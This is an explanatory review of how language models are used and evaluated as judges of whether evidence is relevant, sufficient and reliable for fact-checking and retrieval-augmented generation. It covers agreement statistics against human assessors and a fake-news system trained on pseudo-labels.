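# Using language models to judge whether evidence is sufficient and reliable

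## What it means to judge evidence

A language model acts as a judge when it grades text, evidence or reasoning. In automated fact-checking, the judge receives a claim and the documents returned by a search, then decides whether the claim is true, false or undecided. In retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers questions using documents it is given from a search, a judge can check whether those documents contain an answer. Developers use these judges because people cannot read the material as fast as these systems produce it.

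Researchers disagree about how to build a good language-model judge. Some would prompt a strong general-purpose model, and some would train a smaller model for the task. Others would break the overall grade into small checks, or accept an imperfect judge and correct its results for measured error rates. These proposals are hard to compare partly because the papers use "sufficient", "supported" and "reliable" in different senses.

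### One claim and four bodies of evidence

Suppose that a news site makes the claim "the water plant reopened on Monday". A search might return any of the following.

| Evidence | Relevant? | Supports the claim? | Sufficient? | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official notice confirming that the plant reopened on Monday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An official notice, issued on Tuesday, that the plant is still closed | Yes | No, it refutes the claim | Yes | Yes |
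| An article on the plant's history | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Two anonymous posts that contradict each other | Yes | One does, one does not | No | No |

Relevance means only that the evidence concerns the same subject as the claim. All four bodies of evidence are relevant in this sense, so a search engine that ranks documents by topic may return any of them.

Support is a narrower idea, and *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simple test for it. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". In the table, the statement "the water plant reopened on Monday" is attributable only to the first notice and one of the posts.

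Evidence is sufficient when it contains enough information to decide whether a claim is true or false. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) defines the task as finding what information is enough to predict whether a claim is true. The notice of continued closure is therefore as sufficient as the notice of reopening. Some datasets do not separate refuted claims from claims with too little evidence. HoVer, a collection of claims that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, merges "refuted" and "not enough information" into a single label, "not supported", so a model trained on it does not learn to distinguish the closure notice from the history article.

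Deleting a small detail can make evidence insufficient while leaving its relevance almost unchanged. Without "on Monday", for example, the first notice no longer settles the claim. Atanasova and colleagues made similar deletions in the evidence from three datasets and tested whether trained fact-checking models detected them. The models detected that information was missing in 63% of cases when a date detail was removed, but in only 21% when an adverbial modifier was removed.

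Evidence is reliable if it deserves trust because of its source, its consistency or independent confirmation. If two posts agreed about the plant but both repeated one neighbour's message, they would count as one report. *SAFE-MR* (2026), a study of rumour detection, applies this rule when it labels evidence, so it does not treat repeated accounts from a common source as corroborating each other.

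These properties are all separate from whether the claim is true. Even if the plant did reopen on Monday, the history article would still be insufficient evidence. *SAFE-MR* builds this separation into its test set. It takes a social media post whose truth is known and deletes, pollutes or contradicts the accompanying evidence, so the sufficiency label can change while the truth label stays fixed.

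### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines sufficiency for question answering. Let *Q* be a question and *C* its context, meaning the documents supplied with it. The pair (*Q*, *C*) has sufficient context exactly when there is an answer *A′* that is plausible for *Q* given the information in *C*. A plausible answer is the kind of answer the question asks for, so if *Q* asks for a birthplace, *A′* should be a location. To apply the definition to a claim, we can rewrite the claim as a question, in this case "Did the water plant reopen on Monday?"

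Sufficiency differs from entailment, the relation that holds when one text follows from another. Given *Q*, *C* and a fixed answer *A*, an entailment test checks whether *C* establishes that the answer to *Q* is *A*. If *A* is "yes", the closure notice fails the test, although it settles the question. A context that entails the given answer is always sufficient, but a sufficient context may not entail the given answer, because that answer may be wrong.

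In practice, entailment doesn't always match human judgments of sufficiency. Joren and colleagues collected 115 question-context pairs with human sufficiency labels and ran an entailment model on them, giving it the reference answers. When the model found entailment, the context was sufficient 94% of the time, but it found entailment in only 73% of the sufficient contexts.

The definition also allows a judge to combine stated facts but not to guess at missing links. For example, the birthplace of Bob's mother is not enough to show where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

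Under this definition, documents can be sufficient even if they are false. A forged notice on the water company's letterhead confirming the Monday reopening would be sufficient, because it gives a definite and plausible answer. Joren and colleagues chose this deliberately. They wanted a label that a system could compute while in use, when nobody has the correct answer to compare with, and that errors in a benchmark's reference answers would not affect. A judge that applies the definition correctly will therefore label the forged notice sufficient, so reliability has to be judged as well. Rashkin and colleagues accept the same limit for support and leave source quality to separate measures.

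The definition is harder to apply to contradictory evidence. Each of the two anonymous posts offers a plausible answer, so the pair would count as sufficient if the definition were read literally. Joren and colleagues prevent this by adding that contradictory information makes a context insufficient, and that a context with several plausible answers must contain the means of choosing between them. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a dataset of 4,568 claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. It instead adds a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence, such as the two posts, and for claims that mislead by leaving out context.

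Other papers depart further from the usual meaning of "sufficient". In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), the label is meant for a body of evidence that is clear and unanimous, whatever its strength. Applied literally, that standard would pass a single weak study that nothing contradicts and fail ten strong studies with one dissenter. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity*, have their judge consider whether the pieces of evidence agree, whether they give enough detail to support the story, and whether their sources are credible. The judge then returns a single label, "sufficient" or "insufficient". An advantage of this rubric is that the forged notice ought to fail. But the closure notice has no clear place in it, because the notice is consistent and credible but does not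 support the story. A reader who sees "insufficient" also cannot tell which criterion failed. Sufficiency scores from these papers are not comparable until someone has checked the definitions.

### The "not enough information" label

The usual label for insufficient evidence in fact-checking, "not enough information", comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 short claims. Annotators wrote the claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. Annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information", choosing the last when no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle it. When five annotators labelled each claim in a sample, their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

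The label is disputed partly because it means that sufficient evidence is absent, which the annotators had limited means of establishing. Their instructions advised spending no more than two or three minutes per claim, and the interface showed only the introductory sections of articles. They found 72% of the usable evidence sentences that expert annotators found with no suggested time limit. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which covers the first competition on the dataset, describes the selected evidence as often incomplete. The share of wrong labels can be smaller than the share of missed sentences, because a claim such as "Akshay Kumar is an actor" has dozens of sentences supporting it and needs only one. When Thorne and colleagues rechecked 227 examples, they found four wrong labels.

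Deciding how strong evidence must be is a harder problem. Many readers would say that the sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer" refutes the claim that Shakira is Canadian. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships. Annotators of *AmbiFC* (2021), a dataset of ambiguous claims, also disagreed more often about whether evidence was strong enough than about which way it pointed. They split between "supported" and "neutral" on 20,366 passages, and between "supported" and "refuted" on only 6,248.

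In *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models*, Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025) tested the FEVER label by showing annotators 150 claims that carried it, along with evidence retrieved by their own system. In over 70% of cases, at least one annotator considered the evidence sufficient. This figure overstates the fault in FEVER, because Kolli and colleagues drew the sample from claims for which their system had consistently found something, and because the system could search the open web, whereas the original label referred to Wikipedia. As Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) point out in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, the label applies to a claim paired with particular evidence, so new evidence can change it without anyone having made a mistake. The more informative result may be the low agreement among the human annotators, with a Fleiss'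 kappa of 0.385.

Professional fact-checkers often call a claim false without having evidence that contradicts it. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) examined how fact-checkers had refuted 75 false or mostly false claims. The fact-checkers had evidence that contradicted the claim outright in only 20 cases. In 49, they traced the claim to its source and showed that the source was satire or that the claimant had misread it. In five, they rejected the claim because no trusted evidence supported it. A fact-checker who traced the water-plant claim to a satirical website would call it false. A judge that saw only the history article would have to answer "not enough information", which would be correct under its rules.

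FEVER also provides no evidence for claims labelled NotEnoughInfo, so to train a model on them, Thorne and colleagues had to pair each claim with either a sentence from a similar page or a random sentence. Qiu and colleagues showed how much the choice of substitute matters. They trained a verifier on scientific claims, using a fixed placeholder to represent insufficient evidence. The verifier learned only to detect when evidence was missing: it recognised the placeholder every time, but it recognised none of 54 human-checked cases in which the evidence was on topic but inconclusive.

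For the same reason, when a system answers "not enough information", that is only weak evidence that information was lacking. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) examined 34 claims that their system had wrongly given this label. The judge had the complete reference evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, it abstained on 15 and reached a definite verdict on the other 18, which the system's validation rules then overturned.

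### Prompted and trained judges

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that grades by following written instructions, with no training for the task. In a typical prompt, Joren and colleagues told the model to list the questions that lead to a decision, answer them one at a time, write an explanation and then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. With one worked example in the prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human label in 93% of 115 cases.

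A trained judge is a model, usually a smaller one, whose weights developers have adjusted using labeled examples of the grading task. Human labels are expensive, so developers often have another model, called the teacher, write them. These labels are called pseudo-labels, and the model that learns from them is called the student.

Wei and colleagues followed this route, with ChatGPT as the teacher. They considered its direct outputs unsuitable for deployment because outsiders can't inspect the model or reproduce its results. ChatGPT read news items with retrieved evidence and, for each item, wrote a sufficiency label and a rationale for its verdict. The students were open models, including Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In *SAFE-MR*, people also review every label that the model GPT-5.6-Sol drafts.

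Two techniques recur in this work, instruction tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of an instruction and the desired response. For Wei and colleagues, the instruction contains the news item and the evidence, and the response is the teacher's label with its rationale. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for training by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them. A weight matrix *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. With a rank of 4, meaning that *B* has four columns and *A* four rows, training adjusts only 32,000.

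### Scoring a judge

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge gives the correct label. It is misleading when most items have the same label. If 80 of 100 items have sufficient evidence, a judge that always answers "sufficient" is 80% accurate, even though it cannot tell sufficient evidence from insufficient evidence.

Balanced accuracy exposes this judge. It is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, here (80/80 + 0/20) / 2 = 0.5, the score of a coin toss. Cohen's kappa does so by another route, subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

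κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected if judge and reference assigned their labels independently, each at its own usual rate. The reference label is "sufficient" for 80% of items and the judge's for 100%, so *p*ₑ = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Observed agreement is also 0.8, and kappa is 0. (Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters.)

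Another judge correctly labels 64 of the 80 sufficient items and 16 of the 20 insufficient ones. Its accuracy is also 80%, but its balanced accuracy is 0.8 and its kappa is about 0.49.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that balanced accuracy is the right basis for choosing between judges. In one of their cases, 8.3% of the responses in a safety test broke the rules. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) because harmless responses are so common, but the first, which caught more violations, has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

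They object to kappa partly because it changes with the mix of classes. For the judge that is right on 80% of each class, kappa falls from 0.49 to about 0.22 on a set with 95 sufficient items and 5 insufficient ones, though the judge's behaviour has not changed. They also consider a correction for chance irrelevant when the truth is known. That objection is weaker for sufficiency, because the reference labels are human judgements on which people often disagree.

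## The case for prompting a capable general model

Researchers who favour prompted judges argue that a strong language model already has the main skill the task requires, which is careful reading. The model needs no labelled training data, and a developer can change its task by rewriting the instructions, for example from checking whether a passage supports a sentence to checking whether a set of documents settles a question. A trained judge might need new examples and more training to make the same change.

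The first studies of language models as judges appeared in 2023. Zheng and colleagues had models grade chatbots' answers, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade generated text in a method called G-Eval. According to *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), Zheng and colleagues found that the judges were biased by the order of the answers and favoured long answers and their own. These studies concerned the general quality of answers, so they left open how well a prompted model judges evidence.

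### What a grading prompt contains

A grading prompt contains at least the material, a question about it and the permitted answers. The prompt in *The RAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating retrieval-augmented generation, contains little else. It gives the model a question and some documents, and tells it to output "Yes" or "No", with no explanation, depending on whether the documents are sufficient to answer the question. The prompt does not define "sufficient", so the model must determine how to treat, for example, two anonymous posts that contradict each other about the water plant.

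Longer prompts add definitions and advice. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o that a fluent statement may contain slight inaccuracies. They suggested asking whether it would be accurate to put "according to the citation" before the statement, which is essentially the test that Rashkin and colleagues proposed for support. They then defined the labels "full support", "partial support" and "no support". Other prompts include examples of items with their correct grades.

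Small choices of wording can change what the judge measures. Leung and colleagues wrote one prompt for whether a web page supports a claim and another for whether the page is relevant to it. In the support prompt, a score of 0 covers both refuted and undecided claims, as HoVer's "not supported" label does. The relevance prompt asks both whether the page discusses the claim's topic and whether it provides supporting information. When six models applied the prompts to 624 claim-page pairs, they disagreed on relevance in 263 cases and on support in 115. The disagreements about relevance arose most often when a page was on topic but conflicted with the claim. Leung and colleagues attribute these disagreements to the overlap between the two prompts.

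### Judging whether context is sufficient

Joren and colleagues measured Gemini 1.5 Pro's 93% accuracy in a comparison of five methods on the same 115 question-context pairs. They drew the pairs from four question-answering datasets and deliberately made them hard. Many of the insufficient contexts mention the person or thing the question asks about but don't answer the question.

| Method | Sees the reference answer? | Accuracy |
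|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example in the prompt | No | 93.0% |
| FLAMe, a trained judge | No | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% |
| Entailment model | Yes | 82.6% |
| Text search for the reference answer | Yes | 80.9% |

The prompted model beat the entailment model, even though the entailment model was given the reference answers. The prompted model's margin over FLAMe is harder to interpret. FLAMe cannot process long texts, so Joren and colleagues split each context into chunks and called the context sufficient if FLAMe accepted any of them. FLAMe recognised as many of the sufficient contexts as Gemini did when given an example, but it also accepted more of the insufficient ones. The splitting may partly explain this, since each extra chunk is another chance for a mistaken acceptance.

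The sample is also small. One worked example raised Gemini's accuracy by six percentage points, or seven items. Without it, Gemini got one fewer item right than FLAMe, so prompting's advantage over training in this experiment depends on that example. Joren and colleagues report results for only one example, and a different one might have helped less. Even if the example was typical, a 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 93% accuracy runs from about 87% to 96%.

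### GPT-4o and human assessors at TREC 2024

A much larger comparison comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. In one of its 2024 tracks, participants built systems that answer questions and cite a source for each sentence. Thakur and colleagues took 45 submissions on 36 topics and had both GPT-4o and NIST's assessors judge how fully the first passage cited for each sentence supported it.

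On 22 of the topics, the assessors made 6,742 judgements from scratch and chose the same label as GPT-4o in 56% of them. Given how often each side used each label, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.33. In much of the disagreement, GPT-4o was more lenient. It answered "no support" 1,211 times, compared with 2,338 times for the assessors. In 15% of all cases, it answered "partial support" where the assessor answered "no support".

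On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72% of 4,165 judgements. The label may have helped them, for instance by prompting them to reread a passage they had read too quickly. It may also have led them to accept a judgement they would not have reached alone. The study cannot separate these effects, partly because the two groups contained different topics.

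GPT-4o did better at ranking the systems. Thakur and colleagues scored each system by averaging its labels, counting full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. They then compared the rankings from GPT-4o's and the assessors' labels using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of systems the same way and −1 when they order every pair the opposite way. Tau was above 0.79, so GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on the order of roughly nine pairs in ten.

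Agreement on rankings can be high even when agreement on single sentences is modest. If a judge is lenient towards every system, all the scores rise and the order stays much the same. Random errors also tend to cancel out when a score averages many sentences. GPT-4o was therefore more useful to a developer choosing between systems than to a reader checking whether a particular citation supports its sentence.

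The 56% figure treats every human label as correct, and some were not. To find out who had erred, Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 sentence-passage pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, and had another person judge them from scratch. This person sided more often with GPT-4o:

| How the NIST assessor had worked | Third judge matches GPT-4o | Third judge matches assessor | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with assessor |
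|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| After seeing GPT-4o's label | 52% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The kappas are low because the sample contains only disagreements, so they do not describe ordinary cases. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors had sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle of a passage or had apparently relied on their own knowledge of the topic. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as failing to distinguish police from security specialists and sometimes ignoring the end of a sentence.

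The result suggests that GPT-4o was more accurate than 56% implies, but it rests on one person's judgement. That person clearly favoured "full support", choosing it for half of the pairs, while GPT-4o chose "partial support" for about half and the assessors chose "no support" for 47%. Some of the person's apparent agreement with GPT-4o may reflect a more generous standard than the assessors applied.

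Thakur and colleagues also gave the 537 pairs to Llama 3.1 405B with the same prompt. On the pairs that the assessors had judged from scratch, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. Two models can evidently share a standard that people do not, so a second model's agreement only weakly confirms the first model's verdict.

### Agreement between newer models and people

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024. For the 2025 edition of the same track, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, used GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. On 17 topics, it again ranked the systems much as the assessors did and again gave higher scores, but the size of the increase varied between systems. The assessors gave two of the systems 0.41 and 0.49 for citation support, while GPT-OSS gave them 0.68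 and 0.57, which reverses their order.

Another 2025 track concerned the trustworthiness of news. Participants' systems wrote short reports to help readers assess an article, along with questions a careful reader should investigate. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026) describe the track in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*. Their prompted judge ranked the report-writing systems almost as the assessors did, with a tau of 0.87, but tau was only 0.68 for the questions. Assessors had already done much of the difficult work by researching what a reader of each of the 30 articles needed to know and writing down the expected answers, so the model only had to compare each submission with their list.

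In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) give figures for current frontier models. They had language models turn short data records into sentences, then scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully the sentences expressed the data. This scoring resembles checking whether evidence supports a claim, except that the evidence is a data record rather than a passage. They refined the judge's prompt on 540 items and held out another 108 for a final check.

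| Judge | Exact agreement, 540 items | Within one point, 540 items | Weighted kappa, 540 items | Weighted kappa, 108 new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 67.6% | 89.4% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 66.7% | 88.7% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% | 88.3% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 65.4% | 87.6% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
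| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 54.8% | 80.9% | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human scores by this measure, but the first four rows are close together, and 108 items are too few to rank them. DeepSeek did worst even though Kochelka and colleagues had refined the prompt on it, and its agreement fell sharply on new items. A prompt can overfit to the examples used to write it, much as a model can overfit to its training data.

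Each item has only one human label, so these scores can't be compared with how often two people agree. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) makes that comparison for a different task, scoring 73 claims written by research agents, again from 1 to 5. GPT-5 gave exactly the same score as one annotator on 56% of the claims, and a second annotator did so on 58%. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the first annotator on only 27% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 19%, mostly because they scored too high. All three models still ranked the three research agents in the same order as that annotator. A developer who needs correct scores for single claims would have to test the particular model, since its general reputation would not have revealed these differences.

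Agreement can look much higher when there are fewer grades. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash sorted 70 pairs of clinical claims and quotations into three levels of support. It agreed with one annotator on 91% of the pairs and with the other on 89%, and the annotators agreed with each other on 91%. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers from four models, including itself, into three categories. It agreed with people in 90% to 93% of cases, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.88.

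A three-grade scale does not guarantee agreement with human grades, though. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) evaluates a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. GPT-5.4 graded its answers from 0 to 2, with three examples in the prompt. On whether the answers kept to the retrieved text, GPT-5.4's average grade was close to the human average (1.67 and 1.63), but the grades for individual answers often differed (kappa = 0.40). Agreement on correctness was even lower (kappa = 0.14).

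Measured agreement also depends on which annotator the model is compared with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether sources supported claims. It agreed with one annotator on 94% of claims and with another, who labelled a separate sample, on 82%. It rejected 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, which the paper attributes to an instruction to flag overstated claims. Rewriting the instructions can therefore change the model's standard, as advocates of prompting say, but the people who check its judgments need to apply the same standard.

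A capable judge does not have to be expensive. Leung and colleagues compared eight models on their 624 pairs, having deliberately altered the claims in about 60% of them. The kappas for support ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and no model was clearly better than the others, although the most expensive cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. The models caught at least 86% of even the subtlest alterations. They were more often too strict, rejecting between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support the claim, depending on the model.

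That comparison is limited because all the claims come from one artificial report, and the reference labels began as the verdicts of six models, two of which were also among the eight being tested. A person then reviewed the labels. Still, the strictness in that comparison contrasts with the results at TREC, where GPT-4o and GPT-OSS were too lenient. Whether a prompted judge is too strict or too lenient depends on the model and the task, so a developer cannot correct for either without measuring it first. Some errors come from missing material or misleading cues in the prompt, and others from what the model learned in training.

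### Better prompts

If prompting is the right approach, better instructions should produce better judgements from the same model. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) tested this in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*. They borrowed a method that language students use for true-or-false reading exercises. The model first breaks a claim into simple facts, then checks each fact against the document in four steps:

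1. Does the document mention the subject and object of the fact?
2. Does it explicitly support the way the fact describes them?
3. Does it explicitly support the relation between them?
4. Can the reader infer whatever remains unverified?

Suppose a judge is checking the claim that a water plant reopened on Monday, and the evidence is a notice that reads "Repairs to the water plant ended on Sunday, and it reopened the next day". The notice doesn't include the word "Monday", so a judge that stopped after the third step might reject the claim. In the fourth step, the judge can work out that the day after Sunday is Monday.

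Ye and colleagues tested the prompt on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets of claims labeled by whether a given document supports them. With a direct question and no strategy, the open model Qwen3-30B had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%. The full method raised this to 76.3%, slightly above GPT-4o's 75.9% with an ordinary prompt. A smaller Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters gained more, rising from 72.1% to 75.6%, above the 74.5% that the much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored with a direct prompt.

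Part of the gain came from breaking up the claims. When Ye and colleagues kept that step but removed the four checks, the larger Qwen model lost 0.4 percentage points and the smaller one lost 2.5. On a second benchmark of news and dialogue summaries, both models lost about 1.5 points. Explicit checks and inference were each useful. The larger model scored 75.9% on LLM-AggreFact with only the first three steps and 73.2% with only the fourth.

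The exact wording of the four criteria mattered little. When Ye and colleagues had ChatGPT and Gemini paraphrase them, the larger model's score on LLM-AggreFact changed by no more than half a point. Letting a model reason at length did not help. The version of Qwen3-30B built for extended reasoning scored 74.5% with the same prompt, while producing more than five times as much text. Even with the prompt, the model sometimes rejected a supported fact over a trivial difference in wording.

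MiniCheck-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters trained for this kind of checking, had the best score in the comparison, 77.4%. Training gave it a narrow lead over the much larger prompted models that Ye and colleagues tested. They did not test any frontier model newer than GPT-4o, so the result does not show whether a small trained judge would still beat the best prompted models.

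## The case for training a judge on pseudo-labels

MiniCheck's narrow lead over much larger prompted models suggests that training can make up for size, but training requires labels. Wei and colleagues argue that a stronger model can generate them. They built EASE, a system that classifies news stories as real or fake soon after publication, when there may be little evidence to check them against. It includes a judge that decides whether the evidence is good enough to use.

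Wei and colleagues rejected ChatGPT as the judge because it is a closed model, but small open models give noisy judgments when only prompted. Training open models on ChatGPT's labels is meant to avoid this noise and produce a judge that no longer needs ChatGPT.

### How EASE reaches a verdict

EASE looks for outside evidence first. A general-purpose model (GPT-4o for English stories, Qwen2.5-VL for Chinese ones) writes a search query, takes the top three pages from Google, summarises each one and assesses its relevance and reliability. If the model judges the evidence insufficient, it searches again, with a limit of three rounds.

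A trained judge then labels the evidence "sufficient" or "insufficient". ChatGPT wrote the training labels by checking the evidence for consistency, supporting detail and credible sources. Evidence is labelled "sufficient" if it does well on all three criteria or has only minor problems. ChatGPT followed each label with "because" and a short reason. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the Chinese examples and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the English ones. Training with LoRA needed only two graphics cards.

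If the evidence passes, a classifier uses it to decide whether the story is real. Otherwise, EASE discards the evidence and uses a general-purpose model to assess the story from common sense and general knowledge. A second trained judge checks whether that reasoning is convincing enough for a verdict and whether it follows from established facts. One test story described a march in "the capital of Venezuela, Alaskan". EASE found no usable evidence, but the general-purpose model correctly identified the capital as Caracas. The second judge accepted this reasoning, and EASE correctly classified the story as fake.

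When the reasoning also fails, EASE judges the story by its tone, looking for exaggerated, alarmist or provocative language. This lets it give a verdict on every story, even when a fact-checking system would answer "not enough information". But it also makes the verdicts harder to interpret, because "fake" can mean that reliable sources contradict the story or only that the story sounds sensational.

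### The loss function

EASE's verdicts come from three small classifiers, one each for evidence, reasoning and tone. They are built on BERT, a text-encoding model from 2018. The evidence classifier reads the story, the evidence and the judge's rationale. Wei and colleagues trained it to minimise this loss:

L = αL_a + L_cls

L_cls measures error on the final verdict. It is large when the classifier assigns a low probability to the story's true label, real or fake. L_a measures error on a second task, predicting ChatGPT's sufficiency label from the evidence and the rationale. The weight α is 2 for the Chinese datasets and 1 for the English ones.

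Both terms are cross-entropy losses, equal to −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target label. Suppose the classifier gives 0.8 to the correct verdict and 0.9 to "sufficient". L_cls is then about 0.2. If ChatGPT also chose "sufficient", L_a is about 0.1, and with α = 2 the total is 0.4. If ChatGPT wrongly chose "insufficient", L_a is about 2.3 and the total is 4.8. Training then pushes the classifier towards ChatGPT's mistake, even though the classifier's verdict on the story was right. A wrong pseudo-label can therefore harm EASE through both the judge and the classifier.

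L_a is meant to teach the classifier how far to rely on a given body of evidence. Wei and colleagues tested it on Weibo and Weibo21, two collections of Chinese social media posts, and GossipCop, a collection of English entertainment news. Adding L_a raised the evidence classifier's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on Weibo, 1.8 on Weibo21 and 2.6 on GossipCop.

These gains may not come from better judgement of evidence. The same term raised the tone classifier's accuracy by 3.5 to 5.2 points, although EASE has no judge for tone. The second task may also be too easy, because the rationales in the paper's examples open by stating whether the evidence is reliable. The evidence classifier could often predict the label from those words without weighing the evidence.

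### Tests of the labels and the trained judges

To check the pseudo-labels, Wei and colleagues sampled 100 story-evidence pairs from each of four datasets, the three above and a collection of recent news. Ten annotators assessed the 400 pairs, and their labels matched ChatGPT's 93% of the time.

The strength of that result depends on how many pairs had insufficient evidence. In a separate check of 100 stories per dataset, people found no reliable evidence for 23% of stories on average. If the 400 pairs had the same mix, a judge that always answered "sufficient" would match the annotators 77% of the time. ChatGPT's Cohen's kappa would then be about 0.8, still strong agreement.

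However, the annotators used the same three criteria as ChatGPT, so the 93% figure shows that ChatGPT applied the criteria much as people do. A fault in the criteria would affect both sets of labels, so the figure cannot show that they pick out sufficient evidence.

Wei and colleagues then had five annotators grade evidence for another 400 stories and compared the open models' labels before and after training. Both judges became substantially more accurate. This supports the claim that small models can learn the task from pseudo-labels, although the annotators again followed the same criteria.

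The last test measured how often EASE classified stories correctly with untrained and trained judges. The table also includes each classifier working alone and MIMoE-FND, a competing system that uses no outside evidence. MIMoE-FND was the strongest competitor on Weibo21 and level with the best on GossipCop.

| System | Weibo | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence classifier alone | 0.881 | 0.933 | 0.879 |
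| Reasoning classifier alone | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.873 |
| Tone classifier alone | 0.879 | 0.910 | 0.861 |
| EASE with untrained judges | 0.893 | 0.927 | 0.874 |
| EASE with trained judges | 0.933 | 0.962 | 0.904 |
| MIMoE-FND | 0.928 | 0.956 | 0.895 |

Training the judges removed 37% of EASE's errors on Weibo, 48% on Weibo21 and 24% on GossipCop. EASE with untrained judges did about as well as its best classifier working alone, so the judges added almost nothing. After training, EASE beat each classifier alone by at least 2.5 points.

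A judge that chose among the classifiers at random would leave EASE's accuracy close to the average of the three. The trained judges must therefore be somewhat able to predict when each classifier is likely to be right, unless training the whole system together improved the classifiers. The judges may also have written more useful rationales. The experiment cannot separate these effects, because replacing a judge changes both the choice of classifier and the text the classifier reads.

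The datasets are a weaker test of using evidence than they appear. On Weibo, judging by tone alone was almost as accurate as judging by evidence, and MIMoE-FND came within a point of EASE on all three datasets without searching for evidence. In the usual split of GossipCop, as *DIVER* (2026) describes it, 545 of the 2,830 test stories are fake, so a system that always answered "real" would score 81%. If Wei and colleagues used that split, EASE's lead over MIMoE-FND is only about 25 stories, which could be chance. The 3-point gain from training the judges is about 85 stories and is unlikely to be chance.

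High scores on such datasets can come from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on surface patterns that happen to match the labels. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) investigates this possibility in another widely used news dataset, where many systems score above 99%. EASE's lead over MIMoE-FND is far larger on recent news, where old patterns are less useful.

### No comparison with the teacher

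All these comparisons are between trained and untrained versions of the same small models. Wei and colleagues did not run EASE with ChatGPT as the judge, so their results do not show whether training a student works better than prompting ChatGPT, its teacher. The student might be less accurate than ChatGPT, or it might be more accurate if it learns the general pattern in ChatGPT's labels and ignores some of the random errors. Wei and colleagues had not published a revised version of the paper by February 2026.

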